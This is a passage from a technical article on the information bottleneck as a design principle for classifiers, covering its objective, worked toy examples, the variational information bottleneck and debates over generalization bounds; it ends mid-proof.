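# The information bottleneck as a design principle: an encoder for generalization and a decoder for empirical risk

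## Risk, representations and the information bottleneck objective

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for summarizing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced it with speech as an example. A recording of a sentence holds far more information than its transcript, and someone who cares only about the words can discard the rest. Machine learning researchers later adopted the method as a design principle for classifiers in which an encoder turns each input into a representation and a decoder predicts the label from that representation alone. They hope that an encoder that discards everything irrelevant to the label will leave the decoder little to overfit. Researchers still disagree about what the encoder should discard, how to measure it, and whether discarding it helps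 on new data.

### Empirical risk, population risk and the gap

In a classification task every example is a pair, an input X and a label Y, and an unknown source produces the pairs independently of one another. The learner receives n of them, the training set S, and picks a model w. Each wrong prediction costs 1 and each right one costs 0. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025), in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors*, use the standard definitions:

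- Empirical risk is the average loss on the training set, (1/n) Σ loss(zᵢ, w).
- Population risk is the expected loss on a new example from the same source, E[loss(Z, w)].
- Generalization error is population risk minus empirical risk.

Only the empirical risk can be calculated, because the source is unknown. Anyone using the model cares about the population risk, which equals the empirical risk plus the generalization error. The tutorial *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai, 2020) describes these two terms as generally hard to minimize at the same time.

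To illustrate the difficulty, let X take four values, x₁ to x₄, with equal probability. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 at x₁ and x₂, and with probability 0.1 at x₃ and x₄. The best possible rule predicts 1 for x₁ and x₂ and 0 for x₃ and x₄, and it is wrong 10% of the time.

Suppose the training set holds three examples of each input. All three labels at x₁ are 1, all six at x₃ and x₄ are 0, and x₂ has, by chance, one 1 and two 0s. Because of those two unlikely 0s, a learner that stores the majority label for each input will predict 0 at x₂. It gets one training example in twelve wrong, an empirical risk of 0.083. On new data it errs with probability 0.9 at x₂ and 0.1 at every other input, so its population risk is 0.30 and its generalization error is about 0.22.

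Suppose an encoder first maps x₁ and x₂ to a single value a, and x₃ and x₄ to a value b. Four of the six labels at a are 1, so the learner answers 1 there. Its empirical risk doubles to 0.167, but its population risk falls to 0.10, the best achievable. The generalization error is slightly negative here, which can happen on a single sample. The population risk falls because the encoder pools labels. A majority vote over three labels gives the wrong answer if at least two are bad, which has a probability of 2.8%. With six labels, at least four must be bad, which has a probability of about 0.13%, though the vote also ties 1.5% of the time.

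In general, the encoder W_e maps X to a representation U, and may add noise, while the decoder W_d predicts the label from U. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024) explain the reasoning behind this design in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*. Fitting the labels from U instead of X is meant to prevent overfitting, so the encoder should keep the generalization error small and the decoder should keep the empirical risk small. They also give a theorem for this division. The toy case makes the idea look better than it does in practice, because I chose its encoder knowing the source.

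In practice, the same training set shapes both the encoder and the decoder, and an encoder that separates x₁ and x₂ because of two stray labels reintroduces the overfitting.

### Entropy, mutual information and relative entropy

Merging four inputs into two discards something, and information theory supplies the units for saying how much. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, collect the standard definitions. The entropy of a variable A is

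H(A) = −E[log p(A)],

its average unpredictability, in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural. In the toy source H(X) is 2 bits, since X has four equally likely values, and H(Y) is 1 bit, since the two labels are equally common overall. Conditional entropy, H(A|B) = −E[log p(A|B)], is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Given X, the toy label is a 90/10 coin, and H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits.

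Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

The mutual information I(A;B) is symmetric in A and B and is zero exactly when they are independent. For the toy source, I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which is all the information the input contains about the label.

Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

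D(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P/Q)].

The relative entropy between P and Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, can change when they are swapped, and is infinite if an outcome has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. The mutual information between A and B is the relative entropy between their joint distribution and the product of their separate distributions. In the toy source, the label distribution is (0.9, 0.1) at x₁ and (0.5, 0.5) overall. The relative entropy between them is 0.531 bits. It is the same at every other input, so the average over inputs, which equals I(X;Y), is also 0.531 bits.

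One inequality governs everything an encoder can do. Since the encoder receives X and never Y, the representation depends on the label only through the input. The data processing inequality then gives

I(U;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) and I(U;Y) ≤ I(X;U).

Processing the input cannot add information about the label, and a representation cannot hold more information about the label than it holds about the input.

I(X;U) can also be read as a description length. Tishby and colleagues treat an encoder as a soft partition of the inputs, with about 2^I(X;U) cells on average. Sefidgaran and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper that, for long blocks of m inputs, a codebook of roughly 2^(m·I(X;U)) entries is enough to describe an equivalent block of representations, or I(X;U) bits per input. Learning theorists have long associated short descriptions with good generalization. This probably encouraged the belief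 that a small I(X;U) means a small generalization error, a belief that Sefidgaran and colleagues call controversial.

### From sufficient statistics to the bottleneck

Statisticians have long called a statistic T of X sufficient for Y if it loses no information about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself is always sufficient, so the useful notion is the minimal sufficient statistic, one that can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, describe it as the coarsest grouping of inputs that loses no information about Y. In the toy source, the minimal sufficient statistic is the pair an input belongs to.

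The definition is brittle, however. Change the four probabilities to 0.90, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.10, and no two inputs share a label distribution any more. The minimal sufficient statistic must now keep all four apart to save a sliver of information. The bottleneck relaxes the definition in two ways, by letting the encoder be random and by letting it keep only part of I(X;Y). It chooses p(u|x) to

maximize I(U;Y) − λ I(X;U).

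The compression weight λ sets how many bits about the label each bit about the input must provide to be worth keeping. If the decoder outputs probabilities and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, the lowest possible expected loss is H(Y|U) = H(Y) − I(U;Y). Since H(Y) is fixed, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing this loss plus λ times I(X;U). Tishby and colleagues minimize I(X;U) − β I(U;Y), where β is 1/λ, while Zaidi and colleagues use the form above and write β for λ.

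The 1999 paper reached this objective differently, through rate-distortion theory, which concerns the shortest code that keeps a signal's distortion below a set level. The distortion measure must be chosen first, and for speech nobody knows the correct one. Tishby and colleagues argued that an arbitrary choice of measure makes the choice of features arbitrary too. They instead let a second variable, such as the transcript, determine what is relevant in the signal. *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck* (Shamir, Sabato and Tishby, 2010) later formally described the connection with minimal sufficient statistics.

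Setting the derivative of the objective to zero yields three equations that an optimal encoder must satisfy together:

p(u|x) = p(u) exp(−D(p(y|x)‖p(y|u)) / λ) / Z(x)

p(u) = Σₓ p(x) p(u|x)

p(y|u) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(u|x) p(x) / p(u)

Here D is in nats, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1. The first equation assigns an input most often to representations whose label distribution is close to its own, and a smaller λ makes the assignment sharper. Relative entropy is derived as the measure of closeness rather than chosen, which answers the concern that the distortion measure is arbitrary. The third equation, Bayes' rule, gives the ideal decoder, which needs no fitting once the encoder and the distribution are known.

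The equations are circular, since each one needs the results of the others, and the algorithm exploits the circularity:

1. Start from some encoder p(u|x).
2. Compute p(u) and p(y|u) from it.
3. Insert both into the first equation to get a new encoder, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

Tishby and colleagues proved that the iteration converges. Each update minimizes the same nonnegative quantity over one distribution while the other two stay fixed. This quantity is convex in each distribution separately but not in all three jointly, so the proof does not establish that the solution is unique. Different starting points can lead to different solutions, some only locally optimal.

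### The four-value example

The toy source is small enough to solve completely. Keeping all four inputs separate gives an I(X;U) of 2 bits and 0.531 bits of information about the label. Merging the equal pairs reduces I(X;U) to 1 bit and preserves the 0.531 bits about the label, so merging is better at any positive λ. A constant representation has zero bits of both and scores 0. Merging scores 0.531 − λ, so it is better than the constant when λ is below 0.531.

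That comparison leaves out noisy encoders. One such encoder merges the pairs and then reports the wrong pair with probability q. Zaidi and colleagues give the closed form for a source of this kind. The encoder's output carries 1 − h(q) bits about the input and 1 − h(0.1 + 0.8q) bits about the label, where h(q) is the entropy in bits of a coin with bias q. The last three columns below give the objective at three values of λ.

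| Encoder | I(X;U) | I(U;Y) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four values | 2 | 0.531 | −0.069 | −0.469 | −0.669 |
| Merge equal pairs | 1 | 0.531 | 0.231 | 0.031 | −0.069 |
| Merge, then flip 5.4% | 0.696 | 0.407 | 0.198 | 0.059 | −0.011 |
| Merge, then flip 18.9% | 0.300 | 0.186 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.5 the optimal encoder flips 5.4% of the time, and at λ = 0.6 it flips 18.9% of the time. Noise helps because it reduces information about the input by a larger proportion than information about the label. The clean merge keeps 0.531 bits about the label per bit about the input, compared with 0.585 for the encoder with 5.4% flips and 0.621 for the one with 18.9% flips. As the flip probability q approaches one half, this ratio climbs towards (1 − 2 × 0.1)² = 0.64. The optimal representation is therefore informative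 for any λ below 0.64 and constant above it. Near that limit it keeps little information, with about a third of what is available remaining at λ = 0.6.

The iteration converges to these solutions from a rough initial encoder. In one example, λ = 0.5 and the initial encoder sends x₁ and x₂ to a with probability 0.6, and x₃ and x₄ to a with probability 0.4. The decoder's probability of label 1 at a is 0.58. The first three updates raise the encoder's 0.6 to 0.63, 0.66 and 0.70, and the sequence converges to 0.946, which corresponds to the 5.4% flip rate in the table. At λ = 0.7, the same start falls to 0.5, where the representation is independent of the input. An encoder that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there for any λ, so the constant encoder is a fixed point even when far from optimal.

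In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) studied this threshold for general data. At λ = 1 or above, only the trivial representation can be optimal, because I(U;Y) never exceeds I(X;U). If the label is a deterministic function of the input, learning can begin as soon as λ drops below 1. Label noise lowers the threshold. For two equally common classes with 10% of their labels randomly flipped, their formula gives 0.64. They also used the variational information bottleneck (VIB), a trainable version of the method, to tell handwritten zeros from ones with 20% of the labels flipped. Their networks performed at chance until λ fell to about 0.31, slightly below the 0.36 that the formula gives for balanced classes. Networks with fewer hidden units needed an even smaller λ.

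### A known distribution

Every number in the table uses the true probabilities. Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint distribution p(x,y) is given, and say in a footnote that obtaining a good enough sample is beyond the paper's scope. Users of the method did not have the true probabilities, so, as Shamir and colleagues recount, they substituted the frequencies observed in a sample, with no guarantee on the error.

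The original method has no guarantee for finite samples, and the twelve training examples from earlier show how its objective can favor the wrong encoder when computed from one. On the training frequencies, the correct merge carries 0.459 bits about the label and 1 bit about the input. An encoder that isolates x₁ and groups the other three inputs together carries 0.541 bits about the label and 0.811 bits about the input. Because it keeps more information about the label and less about the input, it scores higher than the correct merge at every λ. On the true source, however, it carries only 0.172 bits about the label, and the best decoder for it errs 30% of the time, as often as the learner that memorized each input separately.

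## The view that the encoder should keep little information about the input

The bottleneck objective chose the wrong encoder in the twelve-example case because the label frequencies in so small a sample were far from the true ones. Supporters of a small I(X;U) regard this as the normal danger of learning and compression as the remedy. Merging inputs pools their labels, so each label frequency is estimated from more examples. Each further distinction between inputs leaves fewer examples for each estimate and makes the estimates less reliable, which can be worthwhile only if the distinction helps to predict the label. On this view, I(X;U) measures how many distinctions the encoder draws, and it belongs in the training objective next to the prediction loss.

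### Estimating information from a sample

Shamir and colleagues gave this argument its first theorems. Take an encoder that someone fixed before seeing the sample, and let |U| be the number of values its representation can take. Write Î(U;Y) for the mutual information computed from the frequencies in n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|I(U;Y) − Î(U;Y)| ≤ (3|U| + 2) log n · √log(4/δ) / √(2n) + ((|Y| + 1)(|U| + 1) − 4) / n.

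The number of possible inputs does not appear in the bound, and the number of labels |Y| appears only in the term that shrinks as 1/n. A coarse representation therefore needs far fewer examples than estimating the whole distribution p(x,y) does. A similar bound holds for I(X;U).

The constants in the bound are large. For the two-value merge in the four-value example, with n = 12 and 95% confidence, the bound is 8.9 nats, although I(U;Y) cannot exceed 0.69 nats. The bound falls to 0.1 nats only with about 3 million examples.

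A trained encoder also depends on the sample, which the theorem above rules out. Shamir and colleagues therefore proved further bounds that hold for all encoders at once. In the worst-case version the number of inputs returns, and the main term grows as √(|U||X|) log n / √n. Another version contains I(X;U) itself:

|I(U;Y) − Î(U;Y)| ≤ √(C log(|Y|/δ) / n) · (C₁ log n √(|U| I(X;U)) + C₂ |U|^¾ I(X;U)^¼ + C₃ Î(X;U)).

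Every term on the right vanishes when the representation is independent of the input. This is their formal reason for treating I(X;U) as a regularizer, a penalty that limits overfitting. Nobody can compute the bound from data alone, because C₁, C₂ and C₃ depend on the unknown distributions of X and Y.

These theorems bound the error in an estimate of mutual information, but a classifier's users care about wrong predictions. Shamir and colleagues connected the two for document classification, where the encoder groups words into clusters and each document supplies many words from the same class. The probability of confusing two classes then falls exponentially with document length, generally faster when I(U;Y) is larger. If the classes are evenly spread, an encoder that keeps a fraction α of the relevant information needs documents about 1/α times as long for a similar error bound. Shamir and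 colleagues called this analysis preliminary, and it relies on many draws from the same class, which an image classifier with one image per prediction does not have.

### The proposal for deep networks

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) applied the idea to networks with many layers. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so by the data processing inequality neither I(X;U) nor I(U;Y) can rise from one layer to the next. The paper proposed plotting every layer on the information plane, whose axes are I(X;U) and I(U;Y), and comparing the layers with the curve of best achievable trade-offs. A good network would discard irrelevant information layer by layer and stay close to that curve.

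They based their argument for compression on the bounds of Shamir and colleagues. The raw input holds the most information about the label, but it has so many values that its empirical I(U;Y) is a useless estimate of the true value. The estimate is reliable for a heavily compressed representation, but that representation may hold little information about the label. The representation with the best worst-case guarantee lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on n. They concluded, "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

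Two steps in this argument are less rigorous than the theorems behind it. Tishby and Zaslavsky give the error in I(U;Y) as O(|U||Y|/√n), omitting the factor log n, which is 11 for a training set of 60,000. They also replace the count |U| with 2^I(X;U), the effective number of cells in the partition. This substitution is natural in terms of codes, but they don't prove it, and the original theorems count every value of U, however rare. If it holds, each extra bit in the representation doubles the bound, and the training set must quadruple to compensate. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun cite a similar later result, in which M bits of compression have the same effect as multiplying the number of training examples by 2^M.

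### A bound on the loss itself

Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega (2018), in *The Role of Information Complexity and Randomization in Representation Learning*, bounded the generalization gap directly. Their loss is the logarithmic loss from before, also called cross-entropy, averaged over the encoder's noise. They assume that inputs, labels and representations take finitely many values. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every encoder and decoder in the class,

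|population risk − empirical risk| ≤ A √Î(X;U) · log n / √n + (C + BΛ) / √n + O(log n / n),

where

B = 1 + √log((|Y| + 4)/δ)

A = √2 · B · (1 + 1/√|X|) / P(x_min)

C = 2|U|/e + B √|Y| log(|U| / P(y_min)).

P(x_min) and P(y_min) are the probabilities of the rarest input and the rarest label. Λ measures how far the decoder's losses are from those of the best decoder for the training frequencies, and it is zero when the two decoders agree.

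Later summaries sometimes change these rates. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun give the factor multiplying the square root as log n / n, but the original has log n / √n. At n = 60,000, the first is 0.0002 and the second is 0.045. They also give the rate of Shamir and colleagues as |X| log n / √n, with the number of inputs where the theorem for a fixed encoder has the number of representation values.

Vera and colleagues explain the role of I(X;U) by comparing pairs of training inputs. On the training set, I(X;U) is at most the average relative entropy between the representation distributions of two inputs. If a noisy encoder gives two inputs nearly the same distribution, the decoder cannot tell them apart, so it cannot fit a separate label to each. If the encoder keeps many inputs distinguishable, the decoder can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. They suggest adding a multiple of √I(X;U)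 to the training loss.

Assuming finite alphabets excludes most practical networks. In *The Role of Mutual Information in Variational Classifiers*, Vera, Rey Vega and Piantanida (2021) extended the analysis to continuous inputs and representations, with a leading term of the same form. They present this result as a theoretical basis for the penalty in the variational information bottleneck, which was already popular in deep learning.

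### Deriving the variational information bottleneck

A neural encoder makes both information terms hard to compute, because p(u) and the ideal decoder p(y|u) require averages over every possible input. Until the mid-2010s, researchers could solve the bottleneck problem mainly for small discrete variables and jointly Gaussian variables. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both distributions with ones that a network can evaluate.

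Take the prediction term first. It equals

I(U;Y) = H(Y) + E[log p(y|u)].

Put a neural decoder q(y|u) in place of the ideal one. Relative entropy is never negative, so this can only lower the expectation:

I(U;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|u)].

The shortfall is the average of D(p(y|u)‖q(y|u)), and it shrinks as the decoder improves. H(Y) is fixed and drops out.

For the compression term, put a fixed reference distribution r(u) in place of p(u):

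E[D(p(u|x)‖r(u))] = I(X;U) + D(p(u)‖r(u)) ≥ I(X;U).

The left side compares the encoder's output for one input with the reference and then averages over inputs, so nobody has to compute p(u). Because this quantity overstates I(X;U) and the decoder's score understates I(U;Y), their combination is a lower bound on the bottleneck objective. Reversing the sign and averaging over the training set gives the VIB loss:

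J = (1/n) Σᵢ { E[−log q(yᵢ|u)] + λ D(p(u|xᵢ)‖r(u)) }, with u drawn from p(u|xᵢ).

The inequalities hold for the true source. When the training average replaces the true expectation, J is only an estimate, and training makes that estimate optimistic.

Alemi and colleagues used a Gaussian encoder. For each input the network outputs K means μₖ and K standard deviations σₖ, and the representation is a random draw from the Gaussian they define. The reference r is a standard Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. For one coordinate, the expected value of log p(u|x) is −½ log(2πσ²) − ½, and the expected value of log r(u) is −½ log(2π) − ½(μ² + σ²). Subtracting and adding up the coordinates gives the penalty in closed form:

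D(p(u|x)‖r(u)) = ½ Σₖ (μₖ² + σₖ² − 1 − log σₖ²).

A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds nothing to the penalty and carries no information. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds 2.32 nats. As σ approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit, so the method needs noise.

One obstacle remains, because a random draw has no derivative with respect to the encoder's weights. Alemi and colleagues used the reparameterization trick, which draws standard Gaussian noise ε separately and sets u = μ(x) + σ(x)ε. For a given ε, u is an ordinary differentiable function of the weights. Training then repeats these steps:

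1. Take a batch of training pairs and compute μ(x) and σ(x) for each input.
2. Draw ε and form u = μ(x) + σ(x)ε.
3. Run the decoder on u and compute −log q(y|u).
4. Add λ times the closed-form penalty and average over the batch.
5. Adjust the weights of both networks to reduce the result.

The penalty can be much larger than I(X;U), the quantity it stands in for. Suppose the encoder in the four-value example uses one coordinate and sends x₁ and x₂ to a mean of 1, and x₃ and x₄ to a mean of −1, all with σ = 0.1. The two clusters hardly overlap, so I(X;U) is almost exactly one bit, or 0.69 nats, but the penalty is 2.31 nats. The other 1.61 nats are the relative entropy between the two narrow clusters and the one broad reference, which is a reason to learn the reference rather than fix it. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, a later paper by Kolchinsky and others, instead bounds I(X;U) through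 the relative entropies between pairs of inputs in a batch. It reports better results than VIB on several datasets, but the computation grows with the square of the batch size.

### The original experiments

Alemi and colleagues first tested VIB on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 256 coordinates in the representation and a simple linear decoder. Their ordinary network misclassified 1.38% of the test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave 1.34%, and VIB with λ = 0.001 gave 1.13%, or about 25 fewer mistakes than the ordinary network on the 10,000 test images. The closest competitor was a penalty on overconfident predictions, whose inventors had reported 1.17%, or about four more mistakes than VIB. Alemi and colleagues claimed only that VIB worked reasonably well alone, not that it was the best regularizer.

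The effect of λ on the error is more informative than the comparison. When λ was very small, the encoder's noise almost vanished and the test error rose above the training error. When λ exceeded about 0.01, the error jumped because the representation held less than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten digits. The best results came from values of λ in between, where the penalty was 10 to 100 bits. Letting more information through kept improving I(U;Y) on the training set but not always on the test set, as supporters of compression would expect.

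The second experiment used ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The inputs were features from a network that other researchers had already trained, and the VIB model consisted of new layers on top of that network.

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated I(X;U) |
|---|---|---|
| Same layers without noise or penalty | 78.75% | – |
| VIB, λ = 0 | 78.87% | over 10,000 bits |
| VIB, λ = 0.01 | 80.12% | about 45 bits |
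| Original network | 80.4% | – |

Discarding more than 99% of the estimated information raised accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, but the result did not improve on the original network. Alemi and colleagues attribute this shortfall to inadequate training or poor settings.

Alemi and colleagues also tried to make the networks mistake photographs for a soccer ball by changing the pixels slightly. The attack succeeded on all 30 images against the networks without VIB. It succeeded on only 17 against VIB, and needed much larger changes. Compression probably does not explain all of this robustness. On MNIST, VIB resisted attacks surprisingly well even when λ was close to zero, and they attribute that robustness to the mathematical form of the Gaussian encoder with its decoder.

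### A current use in concept bottleneck models

More recent work has applied the penalty to interpretability. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can read, such as the color of a bird's wing, and then predicts the class from those concepts. A user can correct a wrong concept and get a better prediction. The design fails if the concept scores also carry other information about the image, which is called concept leakage. Leakage is surplus information about the input, so an obvious remedy is to penalize I(X;C), where C stands for the concept scores.

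*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds two versions of this penalty to existing models. One rewrites the information terms as entropies and cross-entropies, and the other estimates I(X;C) explicitly. The table gives class accuracy in percent for some of the paper's models. CUB is a dataset of birds, AwA2 of animals, and aPY of varied objects. "Soft" models pass on graded concept scores, and "hard" models pass on yes-or-no values. "Joint" models train both stages together, "independent" models train them separately, and "sequential" models predict the concepts one after another.

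| Dataset and model | No penalty | Entropy version | Estimator version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, soft joint | 70.8 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| CUB, hard independent | 64.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| CUB, sequential | 76.1 | 77.7 | 77.4 |
| AwA2, soft joint | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| AwA2, sequential | 88.4 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| aPY, soft joint | 79.7 | 85.0 | 86.0 |

Accuracy rose for every model on CUB, though all remained far below the 91.9% of a network without a concept layer. On AwA2 the changes were small, with some models improving and others getting worse. A leakage score for the soft joint model on CUB fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. For the hard independent model it fell from 3.77 to 3.58, well within the variation between runs. When the researchers replaced predicted concepts with correct ones, group by group, the soft joint model's accuracy on CUB averaged 65.6% with the entropy version of the penalty and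 54.4% without a penalty. When they swapped 64 of the concepts for random ones, the penalized models did slightly worse than the one without a penalty.

It is less clear that compression produced the gains. Galliamov and colleagues tried six penalty weights, found the comparison inconclusive and settled on 0.5. In their measurements, some plain models compressed the input more than the penalized ones did. They argue that the plain models discard useful as well as useless information, while the penalty makes the model more selective. They may be right, but the model with the lower I(X;C) was not always the better one.

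### When the input determines the label

The four-value example had noisy labels, and each value of λ below 0.64 gave a different optimal encoder. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the optimal encoder no longer varies with λ in this way when the label is a function of the input. The best achievable I(U;Y) is then the smaller of its two upper limits, I(X;U) and H(Y), so its curve rises with slope 1 until I(X;U) equals H(Y) and is flat from there on.

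The objective then has the same solution almost everywhere. For any λ between 0 and 1,

I(U;Y) − λ I(X;U) ≤ (1 − λ) I(U;Y) ≤ (1 − λ) H(Y),

and a representation that simply equals the label reaches this maximum. Changing λ therefore does not move the solution along the curve. At λ = 1 every point on the sloping part is equally good.

Their repair is to penalize the square of I(X;U). On the sloping part, where I(U;Y) and I(X;U) both equal some amount r, the objective becomes r − λr². It is largest at r = 1/(2λ), or at H(Y) if that is smaller. Removing the label noise from the four-value example makes H(Y) equal to one bit and gives these optimal values of I(X;U), in bits:

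| λ | Ordinary penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

*Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* reports that Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues showed that any increasing, strictly convex function of I(X;U) can replace the square. The slope of such a penalty rises as I(X;U) grows, while the slope of the curve never rises, so the two slopes are equal at no more than one point.

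The problem persists in practice even when labels are noisy. Most training sets contain each input once, with one label, so the label is always a function of the input within the training set. Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST with a noisy two-unit representation. The ordinary penalty produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, ten compact clusters (one per digit), and total collapse. Collapse occurred at λ ≈ 0.45 instead of the theoretical 1, which they attributed to imperfect optimization and similar practical details. With the squared penalty, increasing λ reduced the number of clusters from ten to six, then three, then one.

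Those intermediate clusters had no useful meaning. One three-cluster solution put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs grouped the digits differently. An even simpler encoder, which outputs the label with some fixed probability and otherwise a constant, is also optimal and lies on the sloping part of the curve. The repair lets a user choose how much to compress, but neither objective favors a sensible grouping over an arbitrary one.

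The result also undermines part of Tishby and Zaslavsky's account. If a network classifies every training example correctly, each of its layers must retain all the label information in the training set, H(Y). Later layers can still compress the input more than earlier ones, but not by losing any of this label information.

Kolchinsky and colleagues offer a reasonable defense of the ordinary penalty. Any λ between 0 and 1 can yield the most compressed representation that loses nothing about the label, which is often the goal in plain classification. But this doesn't explain why test error depended strongly on λ in the VIB experiments. If the ideal solution is the same for every λ in this range, the differences must come from the fixed reference distribution, the Gaussian encoder and the optimization rather than from the bottleneck objective itself.

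### The size of the bounds

The other main objection is that the theorems give no useful guarantee at realistic sample sizes. For the original four-value source with the merging encoder, n = 12, 95% confidence and the best decoder for the training frequencies, the two leading terms of Vera and colleagues' bound add up to about 18 nats. By comparison, a decoder that always gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.69 nats. It takes about 14 million examples for the term with I(X;U) to fall to 0.1, even though the source has only four inputs.

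For images, the constants are too large for the bound to be useful. The factor 1/P(x_min) is at least as large as the number of possible inputs. C grows with the number of representation values, which doubles with each added on-off unit. Twelve such units have 4,096 values, and with 60,000 training examples the term 2|U|/(e√n) alone is 12.3 nats, while a decoder that gives each of ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3 nats.

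Vera and colleagues concede that their bounds may not be the tightest, and say they meant to show which quantities matter. They also report experiments in which I(X;U) and the generalization gap rise and fall together. This defense is fair in principle, because a loose bound can still vary with the right quantities, but loose steps in the proof do not explain the large constant here.

Suppose that 60,000 different images carry random labels from ten classes. An encoder stores the labels and outputs the stored label for each training image and 0 for any other image. It has only ten representation values, so its I(X;U) on the training set is at most 2.3 nats. For the ordinary penalty, it is an optimal encoder on the training set at every λ between 0 and 1. The empirical risk can be close to zero, while the population risk is at least 2.3 nats because random labels are unpredictable. Yet √Î(X;U)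 · log n / √n is only 0.07, so the theorem can hold only if A is large. The factor 1/P(x_min) makes A large, because a sample in which hardly any input repeats must come from a source with many rare inputs.

A small I(X;U) alone cannot guarantee a small generalization gap, because it limits how much information the representation carries about a single input but not how much the encoder has stored about the training labels.

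## The view that what the encoder learned from the training set must also be counted

I(X;U) is computed for a fixed encoder, so it does not capture labels that the encoder stored during training. Some theorists therefore also count I(W_e;S), the information that the trained encoder contains about the training set.

### The memorizing encoder

Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, first asked how much compression helps when the encoder is fixed. For two classes and a representation with an entropy of H bits, they proved that the training error of any decoder is within ε of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

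n ≥ (2^(6H/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The main step is to ignore every representation value with a probability below 2^(−H/ε). Those values have a total probability of at most ε, and at most 2^(H/ε) others remain, so a decoder can label them in only finitely many ways. Removing bits therefore reduces the required sample exponentially, as Tishby conjectured. But the ε in the exponent makes that sample impractically large. With H = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a required sample of more than 2^600 examples.

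Part of that penalty is unavoidable. A representation that takes one value 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% evenly over about 2^92 values has an entropy of only one bit, but a learner needs more than 2^91 examples to see even half of the rare values.

Even this guarantee does not hold for a trained encoder. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues consider two equally common classes, where the input fully determines the label, and an encoder that outputs the label yᵢ for each training input xᵢ. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million equally likely inputs and 10,000 training examples, and that the encoder outputs 0 for any input it has not seen. The decoder copies the representation.

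| | Training set | True source |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0% | 49.5% |
| I(X;U) | 1 bit | 0.045 bits |
| I(X;U\|Y) | 0 bits | 0.040 bits |

This encoder is ideal on the training set, like the earlier one that stored random labels. I(X;U) is even smaller on the true source, because the encoder outputs 0 for almost every input. The 49.5-point gap cannot be detected from either figure.

The example refutes a bound that Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby proposed in 2019:

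generalization error ≤ √((2^I(X;U) + log(2/δ)) / (2n)).

At 95% confidence, the right-hand side is below 0.02 for either value of I(X;U). Their argument implicitly treated the encoder as independent of the training set.

The bound of Vera and colleagues still holds in the example because it includes the factor 1/P(x_min), which Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues interpret as the average number of draws before the rarest input appears. The bound becomes small only when the sample contains even that input many times, and memorizing then does no harm. With a million inputs, this takes at least about 10¹² examples. They suggest learning the compressed features without labels, which would at least prevent the encoder from storing the labels.

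### A bound for an encoder chosen in advance

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved one theorem for each case. The first requires an encoder that is independent of the training set, such as one that someone else trained on other data. It assumes finitely many inputs and a bounded loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

generalization error ≤ G₃ √((I(X;U|Y) ln 2 + G₂) / n) + G₁ / √n.

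The G terms depend on the source, the network and δ, and grow at most logarithmically with n. Information enters linearly instead of exponentially as in the 2019 proposal, and I(X;U|Y) replaces I(X;U).

The proof treats each class separately:

1. Divide the representation values into a "typical" set and a remainder of much rarer values. The remainder has a probability of at most a constant over √n, so it adds little to the error.
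2. Count the typical values. There are about 2^H(U|Y) of them, times a factor that allows for some slack.
3. Bound how far the training frequencies of the typical values can stray from the true ones. This error depends on the logarithm of the count, which turns the exponential into a linear term.

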